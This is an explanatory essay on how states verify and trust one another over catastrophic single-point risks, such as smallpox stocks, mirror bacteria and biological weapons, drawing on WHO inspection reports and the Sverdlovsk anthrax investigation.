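# Verification and trust between states over single-point catastrophic risks

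## Why one state's failure can endanger every other

A single-point catastrophic risk is a danger that one leak, theft or failure anywhere could turn into a global catastrophe. A contagious pathogen that escapes from one laboratory can infect people on every continent. A warhead stolen from one store could destroy a city, and a nuclear state that mistook the explosion for an enemy's attack might retaliate with its own weapons. An artificial intelligence (AI) model is stored as a file of numbers, and whoever copies the file has the model. People far away, with no say over the laboratory, store or computer, would bear much of the harm.

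Governments have faced dangers of this kind since the mid-twentieth century, usually in arms control or public health. Every state's safety depends on how well its rivals guard their laboratories, weapons and models, but those rivals have reasons to keep them secret.

An arms race differs in that its danger grows with the number of weapons. A state worries about how many missiles its rival has and what the rival means to do with them, and a treaty that halves the number on each side makes both safer. With a self-spreading pathogen, the quantity hardly matters, because one vial can start the same epidemic as a thousand. The state holding it need not intend any harm, and its own population may be the first to suffer. A nuclear warhead can pose both problems, because it adds to an arsenal and can also be stolen.

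Climate change also differs from the release of a pathogen, which governments can't correct by doing more later. It builds up over decades from every country's emissions, no one power station decides the outcome, and governments that have done too little can still do more.

### The weakest link

Economists treat protection from such dangers as a public good, meaning that one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and that people benefit whether or not they have paid. Everyone is therefore tempted to let others pay. Within a country, the government can overcome this temptation with taxes and fines. The economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that no authority has those powers over states, so they must supply global public goods voluntarily.

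The damage the temptation does depends on how separate efforts combine. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Under the ordinary rule, the total is the sum of all contributions. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, because a tonne saved in one country is worth as much as a tonne saved in another. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, which the whole world could use once researchers in the United States had developed it. Under the weakest-link rule, the total equals the smallest contribution, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. Barrett puts disease eradication in this class, along with defence against a bioterrorist attack, since a pathogen released in any country would threaten all the others.

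Hirshleifer's finding was fairly hopeful. Communities tend to fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary one, because nobody can rely on a neighbour's effort to make up for their own shortfall. They tend to fall furthest short under the best-shot rule.

Barrett is more pessimistic about pathogens. A country that spends money on preventing a release gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit, and it cannot count on every other country to be as careful. He therefore expects governments to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Both arguments can hold, but Hirshleifer's works best when every participant can afford to do its part and can see that the others are doing theirs. Between rival states, either condition may fail.

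When a weak participant lacks the means to do its part, it makes sense for the others to help. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that some countries could not have eliminated smallpox on their own and that success depended on outside assistance. His chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods cites an estimate that about $100 million of international aid, spread over roughly ten years, helped to secure benefits of $1.35 billion a year. Even so, donors gave little more than the World Health Assembly required.

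### A worked example

Custody means guarding a dangerous item, by physical and organisational measures, so that nobody loses, steals or releases it. Suppose several custodians hold the same pathogen, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a release in any year. Each custodian then has a 99.9% chance of getting through a year safely. Two custodians over 50 years add up to 100 custodian-years, and the chance that all of them pass safely is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. That leaves about a 9.5% chance of at least one release. With twenty custodians, the same period contains 1,000 custodian-years, and the chance of a release rises to about 63%.

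The table repeats the calculation for a yearly chance ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Yearly chance of a release, per custodian | 1 custodian, 50 years | 2 custodians, 50 years | 20 custodians, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Custodians are rarely alike. If one of the twenty is careless, with a 2% yearly chance of a release, while the other nineteen stay at 0.1%, the chance of a release within 50 years rises to about 86%. Bringing the careless custodian up to the standard of the rest lowers it to 63%, slightly better than the 64% achieved by making the other nineteen perfect instead. Hirshleifer's rule that only the minimum counts is therefore a simplification when applied to custody, because every extra custodian adds some risk, although a bad one can add more than all the good ones together.

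The arithmetic holds only if failures are independent, and they may not be. If all twenty custodians had bought the same faulty containment equipment, they might fail together or not at all, and the chance of at least one failure would drop towards the 4.9% of a single custodian. A war or an economic collapse, by contrast, raises each custodian's own chance of failure. The calculation also covers only known custodians. A third custodian, hidden from the other two, would raise the true figure from 9.5% to about 14%, but people would still quote the lower one.

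The example helps compare arrangements but is of little use as a forecast, mainly because the 0.1% is a guess, chosen to make the sum easy to follow. Fifty years without an accident would not show that a custodian's yearly risk is that low, because a custodian with a 1% yearly risk would still have a 61% chance of having no accident in that time. A release also would not always cause a catastrophe, since some pathogens infect a few people and die out.

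### Three forms of cooperation

In this calculation, states can change the number of custodians and the chance that each one fails. They can agree that nobody will create the dangerous thing, which keeps the number at zero. They can leave it with a few custodians, or they can let many hold it under common rules and try to lower the chance that each one fails.

In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett uses the term mutual restraint for agreements on what states ought not to do. Mirror bacteria are the clearest current candidate for such an agreement. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses almost only one version of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite versions. Immune systems, the viruses that prey on bacteria and most antibiotics work by fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules,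 so they might have little effect on it.

No mirror organism exists, and the ability to make one is probably at least a decade away, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). The same document reports that in December 2024, 38 scientists urged that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed the fears to be wrong. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. A UNESCO bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. However, academics in Singapore wrote in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that no binding global ban exists and that scientists disagree about how early research toward a mirror bacterium should stop.

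That disagreement comes from dual use, meaning that the same work has permitted civilian or defensive uses and prohibited or dangerous ones. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. But the techniques for making them would also help someone build a whole mirror organism. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting of January 2025, therefore recommends that regulators separate mirror components from anything that can replicate itself.

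States have to show restraint early. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work with China in particular, and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it.

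Once a dangerous thing exists, states can try to limit how many of them hold it, as they have with the smallpox virus, which officially remains in one American and one Russian laboratory. Having fewer holders reduces the chance that one of them will fail. But it also gives the holders a privilege, and every other state has to trust them to be careful. A state that resents this has a motive to keep a hidden stock, which would defeat the purpose of limiting the holders.

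When a technology has wide benefits, as most of medicine and nuclear power do, many parties usually hold it under common rules. Within one country, a government can enforce such rules. Under U.S. government policy, researchers who seek federal money for work in the life sciences must declare in writing whether their project could make a biological agent more dangerous. An independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a laboratory that fails to report dangerous results can lose its funding for up to five years. This enforcement depends on the government's money. Sovereign states have no common funder, so an international version needs another reason for its members to comply and another way to find out whether they do.

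### What a state may want to know about its rival

Verification is the process by which one state gains evidence that another is keeping an agreement. The host is the state whose site or item is checked, and the inspector is the party that checks it. States also verify without entering each other's territory, using their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which are called national technical means.

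A government worried about a rival's dangerous holdings may want to know whether the rival obeys an agreed limit, whether it guards what it has, and whether it would give warning of an accident. People often treat these as one question, although the evidence for one may be useless for another. Satellite photographs can help to count missile silos, but they do not show whether a storeroom's alarm works or whether its guards have been paid. Whether a state obeys the limits it has signed does not determine how well it guards its stock.

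A state's promise to warn others is even harder to check, because it concerns how the state will act in a future emergency, when its government will be frightened and embarrassed. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, which Chinese authorities at first kept secret while it spread abroad. This broke no international reporting rule, because the health regulations then in force required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. States have since revised those regulations, but the episode shows that an outbreak can reach other countries before their governments learn of it.

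No set of agreed checks can rule out undetected cheating, and the chance that remains is called residual uncertainty. In ordinary arms control, states can often accept it because a few hidden missiles among thousands would not change the balance of power. They can tolerate much less of it for single-point risks, since one hidden vial or one copied model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The cheater would be in danger too, which ought to weaken the motive to cheat but does not remove it. According to Kalra and colleagues, somebody might still build mirror life because they disbelieve the warnings, are confident they can control the organism, or hope to use it as a weapon.

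More access would reduce the uncertainty, but access that proves compliance may also weaken the host by revealing its secrets, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who examines a warhead closely enough to be sure that it is real may learn how to build one. A tour of a laboratory's locks, cameras and guard posts can reassure visitors that it is secure, but it can also teach a dishonest visitor how to get past them. The trade-off has obstructed arms control for decades, though it is more severe in some fields than in others. Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy both infeasible and destabilising for mirror life, where there is no weapon yet to protect and the materials are available around the world. Advanced AI is closer to the warhead case, because the system being inspected is itself worth stealing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General,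 therefore asked in June 2025 for ways of verifying claims about such systems that would be trusted and visible but also confidential.

Arrangements can be compared by asking four questions. The first is what is being guarded, since a virus, a warhead and a data file need different kinds of protection, and only some of them can be counted. The second is what inspectors may see, and who chooses the time and place. The third is what stays hidden, either by agreement or because nobody has found a way to inspect it. The fourth is what happens when something goes wrong, including who has to tell whom, how soon, and what help or penalty follows.

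## Smallpox: two rivals hold the last known virus

Two laboratories hold the last known stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, in Atlanta, and the other to VECTOR, a Russian state research centre for virology and biotechnology in the Siberian town of Koltsovo. The World Health Organization (WHO) sends experts to inspect both, in principle every two years.

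Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The stored virus is frozen but would be infectious if thawed correctly. The WHO's *Smallpox* puts the death rate at up to 30% and the incubation period at 7 to 17 days, long enough for an infected person to reach another continent before falling ill. Most countries gave up routine vaccination around 1980, so few younger people would have any protection.

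### How the virus came to two laboratories

The last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following summer Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox while working one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September 1978. Her mother caught a mild form from her and survived. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, killed himself. Government investigators thought the virus had probably travelled through the air ducts, but a prosecution of the university failed, and nobody has established the route.

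A WHO team had inspected the laboratory before the accident. According to the inquiry, the team told Bedson that his facilities fell short of WHO standards but asked only for a few changes in procedure. Bedson had also misled the team about how much work he was doing. His workload was rising as he hurried to finish before the laboratory closed.

The infection strengthened the case for keeping the virus in as few places as possible. In the mid-1970s, around 75 laboratories had told the WHO they held variola. The WHO asked them to destroy it or send it to one of a few approved sites, and most did so within a few years. Britain sent its collection to Atlanta in 1982, and South Africa destroyed its own in 1983. The Soviet stock stayed in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved it to VECTOR, once a centre of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

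South Africa still had pieces of the virus's DNA, which cannot infect anyone. It destroyed them in January 2014 in front of WHO biosafety staff and other witnesses, according to the WHO's report to its member states, *Smallpox eradication* (2019). For most earlier stocks, the WHO had relied largely on what laboratories told it.

### An inspection, step by step

The inspections are based on resolution WHA60.1, which the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO member states, adopted in 2007. According to the WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, the resolution requires the WHO to check every two years that storage and research at both sites meet the highest requirements of biosafety (protection against accidents) and biosecurity (protection against theft and misuse). The resolution is not a treaty, and inspectors still need the host's consent to enter.

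Inspectors usually visit after the laboratory has shut down for yearly maintenance and staff have decontaminated it. The inspectors can then enter rooms that would be hard to visit while people were handling live virus.

The WHO's published report (2018) on the May 2017 visit to Atlanta shows the routine. The inspectors met a day early to go through the agenda and protocol. Before entering the high-containment area, they reviewed how the CDC had decontaminated it. They organised their work under the 16 headings of a European laboratory safety standard, which range from staff training to transport, but did not judge whether the CDC met the standard.

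Two representatives of VECTOR observed the inspection but had to leave when the inspectors held closed discussions and when they gave the CDC their results. The WHO says it includes observers to share good practice and to ensure that both sites get equal treatment. The arrangement also lets each rival see that the other is undergoing a real inspection, without receiving a list of the other's weaknesses.

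The visit lasted five days. The team spent one of them touring the laboratory, its mechanical systems, the long-term store and the isolation hospital where the CDC would treat an infected employee. Only two inspectors could enter the store. The team examined the storage areas, the logbooks and a new electronic inventory that automatically records changes. American federal regulators check the inventory every year. The published report does not describe the inspectors counting the vials themselves, or any testing of the contents.

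Because of the shutdown, the inspectors saw nobody working with the virus. An earlier team had anticipated this and asked the CDC to record its procedures. The 2017 team picked a documented transfer of material out of the laboratory and watched the security footage, which matched the written rules. Footage that the inspectors choose is better evidence than a demonstration by staff who know they are being watched. However, the CDC kept recordings only for a set period, and one clip covers very little of two years' work.

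The inspectors graded their findings by urgency. Priority 1 means an improvement is advisable, Priority 2 means the host must fix a problem in good time, and Priority 3 means it must act immediately. A separate category, called observations, covers praise and side remarks. The inspectors made no Priority 3 findings in 2017. Their Priority 2 findings included training records that trainers had not consistently signed and some second-barrier filters that were not yet part of regular maintenance. The inspectors also wanted a review of the evidence that decontamination works on variola, which survives outside the body better than Ebola does. They had asked for the test protocol for fumigating the hospital's patient rooms but had not received it.

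Details like these suggest that the inspection was more than a courtesy visit. Earlier inspectors had noticed that the air hose connectors repeatedly trapped the gloves of workers' protective suits, and by 2017 the CDC was replacing the connectors. But closing a finding did not always mean that the problem had been solved. The team closed a recommendation to look into radios for the suits even though the CDC had found none that met its security requirements.

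At the end of the inspection, the inspectors presented their findings to the CDC, and the WHO asked the CDC for a plan of action within 30 days of receiving the report. The report says that it "places no responsibility on the WHO" and that safe storage and research remain the CDC's job. Findings still open at the next visit count towards that visit's grades. Apart from that and the embarrassment of publication, the report mentions no penalty.

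Under WHA60.1, the WHO publishes each inspection report after removing scientific and security details. The public can therefore learn that the inspectors had no concerns about security at the CDC in 2017, but not how the locks and alarms work. The trade-off between transparency and security is mild here because each host already has the virus. An observer from the other site has little reason to spy on the freezers, and redaction mainly keeps useful information from thieves.

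### Late visits and an explosion

The WHO's published list shows whether the visits have come every two years. The table gives the month each inspection began and the time since the previous one at the same site.

| CDC, Atlanta | Years since last visit | VECTOR, Koltsovo | Years since last visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | – | November 2009 | – |
| May 2012 | 3.2 | October 2012 | 2.8 |
| May 2015 | 3.0 | December 2014 | 2.2 |
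| May 2017 | 2.0 | October 2016 | 1.8 |
| May 2019 | 2.0 | January 2019 | 2.3 |
| May 2022 | 3.0 | October 2023 | 4.7 |
| May 2024 | 2.0 | November 2025 | 2.1 |
| April 2026 | 2.0 | | |

Inspections every two years would have meant nine visits to each site over this period, but the list has eight for the CDC and seven for VECTOR. The first inspections after 2019 came about a year late at the CDC and more than two and a half years late at VECTOR. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains part of the delay, but by then Russia had also begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both sites have since returned to roughly the agreed interval.

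WHO documents give conflicting dates for some inspections. The report on the 2017 visit mentions inspections in 2010 and 2013 that are missing from the list, and a report to WHO's Executive Board dates the CDC's May 2022 inspection a year later. If the 2010 and 2013 visits were separate from those listed, the early gaps between inspections were shorter than they look.

During the long gap at VECTOR, a gas container caught fire on the fifth floor of a six-storey building there on 16 September 2019, according to the Russian state news agency TASS, as relayed in Blaze Media's *Only two facilities in world hold deadly smallpox virus* (2019). The container exploded, shattering windows and starting a fire. Russia said there was no threat of contamination, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Explosion and fire at Soviet-era biological weapons facility holding smallpox and Ebola*.

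No outbreak followed, which supports the Russian account. But WHO inspectors had left VECTOR seven months before the explosion, and the list shows no other visit until four years after it. The WHO may have asked for documents or explanations in the meantime, but governments that wanted to know how close the fire had come to the virus still had to depend mostly on Russia's word. UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency* reports that an earlier inspection found VECTOR safe for smallpox work on condition that staff strictly applied the protocols. Inspectors who visit during a shutdown, and sometimes years apart, have few ways to tell whether staff are doing so.

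If smallpox escaped, the WHO could draw on an emergency supply of vaccine. In 2019 it held 2.8 million doses in Switzerland and had pledges of another 27 million from France, Germany, New Zealand and the United States. Its advisers estimated that stockpiles around the world held 600–700 million doses. They recommended vaccinating patients' contacts and emergency workers rather than whole populations, so the supply might be enough for an outbreak that doctors caught early.

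### The inspection that followed America's withdrawal

The WHO inspected VECTOR from 3 to 8 November 2025 and the CDC in Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The WHO (2026) reported that the inspectors found nothing at the CDC that required immediate correction. They concluded that the CDC still complied with international standards, but named some areas for improvement and asked for another plan of action. The October 2023 inspection of VECTOR had also found that the site met international standards and that the virus was in safekeeping.

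Between these two latest visits, the United States left the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on taking office in January 2025, and according to the US government it took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice. The inspectors arrived in Atlanta about three months later, which kept the CDC's inspections on schedule.

The United States had supported the inspections before, and may have continued with them partly because refusing would have given Russia an excuse to close VECTOR to the inspectors. The visit showed that a state can leave the organisation and still admit its inspectors. It also showed how much the system depends on consent, since Russia or a later American government could decline the next visit without breaking a treaty.

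Inspections reassure other states less when the reports are published slowly. The report on the May 2017 inspection is dated April 2018, and the one on the May 2022 inspection of the CDC has a reference number from 2024, according to the WHO (2024). By the time outsiders can read a report, the next inspection may be due. The WHO was faster in 2026, when it published its report on the CDC within about five months of the inspection.

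### Forgotten, hidden and remade virus

Inspecting two storerooms cannot show that the virus is nowhere else. In mid-2014 government employees found old vials labelled variola in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, while preparing to move a laboratory of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, according to Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been*. The authorities took the 16 suspect vials to the CDC for testing. Six contained variola, all of it still viable. Scientists already knew three of the strains, but a fourth was new.

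The vials had been in Bethesda for decades, including the whole time the United States was telling other countries that its only stock was in Atlanta. American officials apparently believed this, so a state can make a false declaration without lying. Checking in Atlanta, however thorough, would not have revealed the mistake. The vials were found by chance when a laboratory moved. After the CDC sequenced the virus, staff destroyed the vials in front of WHO biosafety personnel and other witnesses. This is probably about the best response a state can make to such a discovery.

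Inspections within a single government have gaps too. In 2016 Congress's auditors found that most American agencies with high-containment laboratories used inspections or audits to oversee them but often did not routinely report the results to senior officials, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The FDA met five of the auditors' six criteria but fell short in its policies for reporting incidents.

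A deliberately hidden stock of the virus would be harder to find than a forgotten one. A vial fits in any freezer and gives off nothing that a satellite could detect. The Soviet Union secretly prepared smallpox as a weapon while helping the WHO eradicate the disease, so it is plausible that a government might hide a stock, though this does not prove that a third one exists.

A third stock could also be newly made. In 2015 a group of independent experts advised the WHO that synthetic biology had raised the risk of smallpox returning. In 2016 scientists told the WHO's advisory committee on variola research that they had synthesised horsepox, a related virus, and a journal published the work in January 2018. For most of the twentieth century, a state could have the smallpox virus only if it had kept some or obtained it from somebody else. Destroying every vial would once have removed the danger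 for good, but now someone might still make the virus again.

Under the WHO's recommendations, no one may genetically engineer variola or try to produce live virus from its DNA, and only the two repositories may hold more than 20% of its genome. But the WHO relies on governments to write these rules into their own guidelines or laws, and its inspectors visit only Atlanta and Koltsovo. At an Executive Board meeting in January 2024, the Russian representative called for measures against the illegal use of published variola genomes, according to the WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024). The request is sensible, but the inspections were not designed to detect such use.

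### Destroying the virus or keeping it

WHO member states have agreed several times that the remaining stocks should be destroyed. A committee of experts first proposed destroying them by the end of 1993. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a date in June 1999, but in 1999 it allowed the two countries to keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest. In May 2002 it let them keep the virus for longer, without a fixed deadline, under resolution WHA55.15 (reproduced in the National Library of Medicine's online exhibition *Smallpox*). In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but again set no date.

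D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who had led the WHO's eradication campaign, wanted the virus destroyed. He saw little public health value in keeping it and thought even a small chance of escape was unacceptable. He also argued that destroying it would establish a clear rule that anyone caught with the virus after an agreed date was guilty of a crime against humanity.

Kathleen Sebelius, then the American health secretary, made the opposite case in 2011. She agreed that the stocks should be destroyed one day, but argued that scientists should first finish the drugs and vaccines that an outbreak would require. Undisclosed or forgotten virus might exist elsewhere, she said, and somebody might recreate it. The find in Bethesda three years later supported her point about forgotten virus, and the horsepox work supported her point about recreating it.

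Hidden virus is a reason to prepare for smallpox, but it does not by itself show that preparation needs live variola, so her argument does not refute Henderson's. Smallpox vaccines contain a different, milder virus, and hundreds of millions of doses already exist. Doctors could also collect fresh virus from patients in an outbreak, though an outbreak would be a bad time to start testing drugs. But Henderson's rule would make possession clearly criminal without making it easier to detect, and a government ready to use smallpox as a weapon might not care much about the law.

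The dispute is therefore about which research still requires the live virus. In 2010 independent experts reviewed the programme for the WHO and found little scientific need for it. The main remaining reason was that drug regulators might demand evidence from variola itself before approving a treatment or vaccine. Inger Damon, who headed the CDC's work on poxviruses, replied with two colleagues in 2014 that the research was unfinished. One difficulty is that variola naturally infects only people, and no patients are left on whom to test a drug. Scientists have to rely on experiments with cells and animals, and results from a related virus may not hold for variola. Damon was an expert on the subject, but she also worked for one of the two institutions that would lose its stock if the virus were destroyed.

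The WHO's advisory committee took a middle position in 2018. Most members saw no need to keep live variola for new vaccines beyond the studies already approved. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. A majority thought developing antiviral drugs still did, and they wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which American regulators had approved that July.

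American regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. In November 2024 the committee nonetheless recommended that both laboratories keep developing antivirals, the WHO reported in 2025. People who favour destruction can reasonably suspect that the requirements change whenever researchers meet them, but the committee did have a new reason. In rare cases, the virus that causes mpox, a related disease, had become resistant to tecovirimat in patients who took the drug for a long time. For diagnostic tests, the committee advised using as little live variola as possible.

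Mpox also changed the politics. At the 2024 board meeting, the head of the WHO's emergencies programme recalled that the organization was under pressure to cut back its work on this family of viruses when the Assembly discussed smallpox in 2019. From 2022 to 2024, 128 countries reported more than 124,000 confirmed cases of mpox and 272 deaths, and doctors used vaccines and drugs that came from smallpox research. Their use is evidence for the research programme as a whole, though not necessarily for the part that uses live variola. Switzerland asked the board to discuss the destruction of the smallpox stocks separately from mpox in future, because the two raise very different questions.

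The United States told the same meeting that it would support destruction only when the world was ready for an outbreak and research no longer needed the virus. Russia wanted to use live variola to develop more antivirals. Thailand repeated its long-standing demand that the stocks be destroyed. It argued that, while they remained, the states that wanted to keep the virus should pay for developing countries to get new vaccines and treatments cheaply, because every country bore the risk.

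The Assembly endorsed keeping the virus stocks later in 2024, after the advisory committee had recommended it by consensus. The Assembly plans to review the decision in 2029 or sooner, according to the WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Unless the United States rejoins the WHO before then, it will have no vote in that review, even though it holds one of the two stocks.

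## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers every laboratory and vaccine factory in its member states, but no organisation is responsible for inspecting them. By contrast, the WHO's smallpox inspectors have two known buildings to visit. The convention had 189 members by mid-2025, according to CBW Events (2025), a reporting service that follows its meetings.

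Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. They also give up equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins as weapons. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of biological weapons in war.

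The ban therefore depends on purpose, and much of the equipment is dual use. An inspector who found tanks for growing bacteria would still have to work out whether the staff meant to make a vaccine or a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections, partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained to the Council in 2022, accusing the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

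Members also exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes, but the declarations are not legally binding. A British government paper cited in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) gives this lack of legal force as one reason for their limited success.

If someone alleges an attack, the UN Secretary-General can send investigators, but only with the consent of the state they want to enter. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia, China and 16 other states asked in October 2026 for a review of this mechanism, whose core procedures date from 1990. A review could modernise the rules, but it would also give governments that dislike outside investigators a chance to restrict them.

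### Two outbreaks in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were the Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. In 1973, a year after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed and produced biological weapons. The programme continued in secret after the Convention took effect in 1975.

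A 1971 outbreak had already shown how Moscow might behave after an accident. Smallpox infected ten people and killed three of them in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. The first known patient was a young scientist on a research ship that had sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, an open-air test site for biological weapons. Local authorities stopped the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination. Moscow did not tell the WHO, although international health rules then required governments to report smallpox.

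The outside world learned the details only in 2002, when researchers in the United States published a Soviet medical report that had survived in Kazakhstan. By then, Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, had said that a weapons test caused the outbreak. The medical report suggested instead that the scientist might have caught the virus ashore. There is strong reason to suspect the test site, but nobody has proved the connection.

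In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. When reports reached the West the following year, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the time. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. The evidence suggested a military accident but could not show how the victims had caught the disease.

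The meat story was hard to dismiss because parts of it were true. Anthrax had long occurred among livestock in the region, and sheep had died of it that spring. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them in people who had supposedly eaten bad meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and several American colleagues found the story plausible but wanted more evidence. Although they were experts and had questioned doctors who were there, the Soviet government controlled what they could see.

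### How outsiders reconstructed the leak

Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk. His team first went in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported the results.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the researchers had to find other evidence. The Russian government's list for compensating bereaved families gave the names and addresses of 68 people who had died. The team visited the graves and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, as well as nine survivors or their families. Russian pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, which indicated that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. From this evidence, the researchers identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

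They then asked where each patient had been during the day in the first week of April. They knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and placed 60 of these in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died in six villages further south along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

Five patients who were army reservists helped date the release. They lived and worked well away from the strip but had attended classes at a base inside it, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first recorded illness among all the patients began on 4 April, which left a short period in which the release could have happened. Archived readings from the city's airport showed a northerly wind along the strip for most of 2 April, while fewer than 2% of readings from the rest of the month showed wind from that direction.

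Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. The sick people and dead sheep lay along a single line that matched the wind that day, which would be a remarkable coincidence if contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. The weather readings were especially useful because an archive in Colorado held a copy that the KGB could not reach.

The study could not explain why none of the patients was younger than 24. It also did not establish what the military had been doing at the compound or what had gone wrong there. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had moved to the United States, blamed a maintenance mistake in an interview with PBS Frontline. He had not worked at the compound, so his account was probably second-hand. According to Frontline's website, Western inspectors had never been allowed into the compound.

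Establishing the most basic facts had taken 15 years, a change of regime and some brave pathologists. Russia's government remained divided. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, was quoted in May 1992 as saying that the KGB had admitted military responsibility. The chairman of his committee on biological disarmament then cast doubt on that account.

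### Visits to each other's laboratories

By this time American and British officials were visiting Russian laboratories. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in late 1989 and described the secret programme. Under pressure from both governments, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev then invited their officials to Biopreparat sites.

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). His account is valuable because the American and British reports on the visits remain classified, although he was writing as one of the inspectors.

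The two sides first negotiated which sites to include, how long to stay and how many people to send. This gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The table lists the visits that followed.

| When | Places visited | What the visitors found |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad, Soviet Union | Closed rooms, and false explanations for some of the equipment |
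| December 1991 | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and Swiftwater, United States | Remains of the weapons programme that ended in 1969, and a military vaccine supplier |
| October 1993 | Pokrov and Berdsk, Russia | Signs of banned work since 1975, including large-scale production |
| January 1994 | Omutninsk and Obolensk, Russia | Similar signs at Omutninsk, and some dismantling at Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Vigo, Groton and Plum Island, United States | A derelict plant from the 1940s at Vigo, a working drug company and an animal disease centre |
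| March 1994 | Liverpool, United Kingdom | A company that had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops |

At Obolensk the hosts kept visitors out of some rooms by claiming a quarantine. At the VECTOR laboratory in Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. VECTOR did not receive the declared Soviet smallpox stock until 1994, so the visitors had come across signs of undisclosed work.

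After these visits, the three governments tried to agree on firmer rules. In a joint statement of September 1992, Russia said it had ended its offensive research and agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. Six working groups were to discuss further steps, including exchanges of scientists and help in converting weapons plants to peaceful uses, but of all these measures only the visits took place.

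The rules still left room for evasion. Some Russian plants shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, but Russia defined each site by its legal ownership, so visitors who wanted to look next door had to use up one of their four permitted visits. When Russia held an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in November 1992, the American and British observers ended up asking the questions. The Russian investigators watched and concluded that nothing improper was going on.

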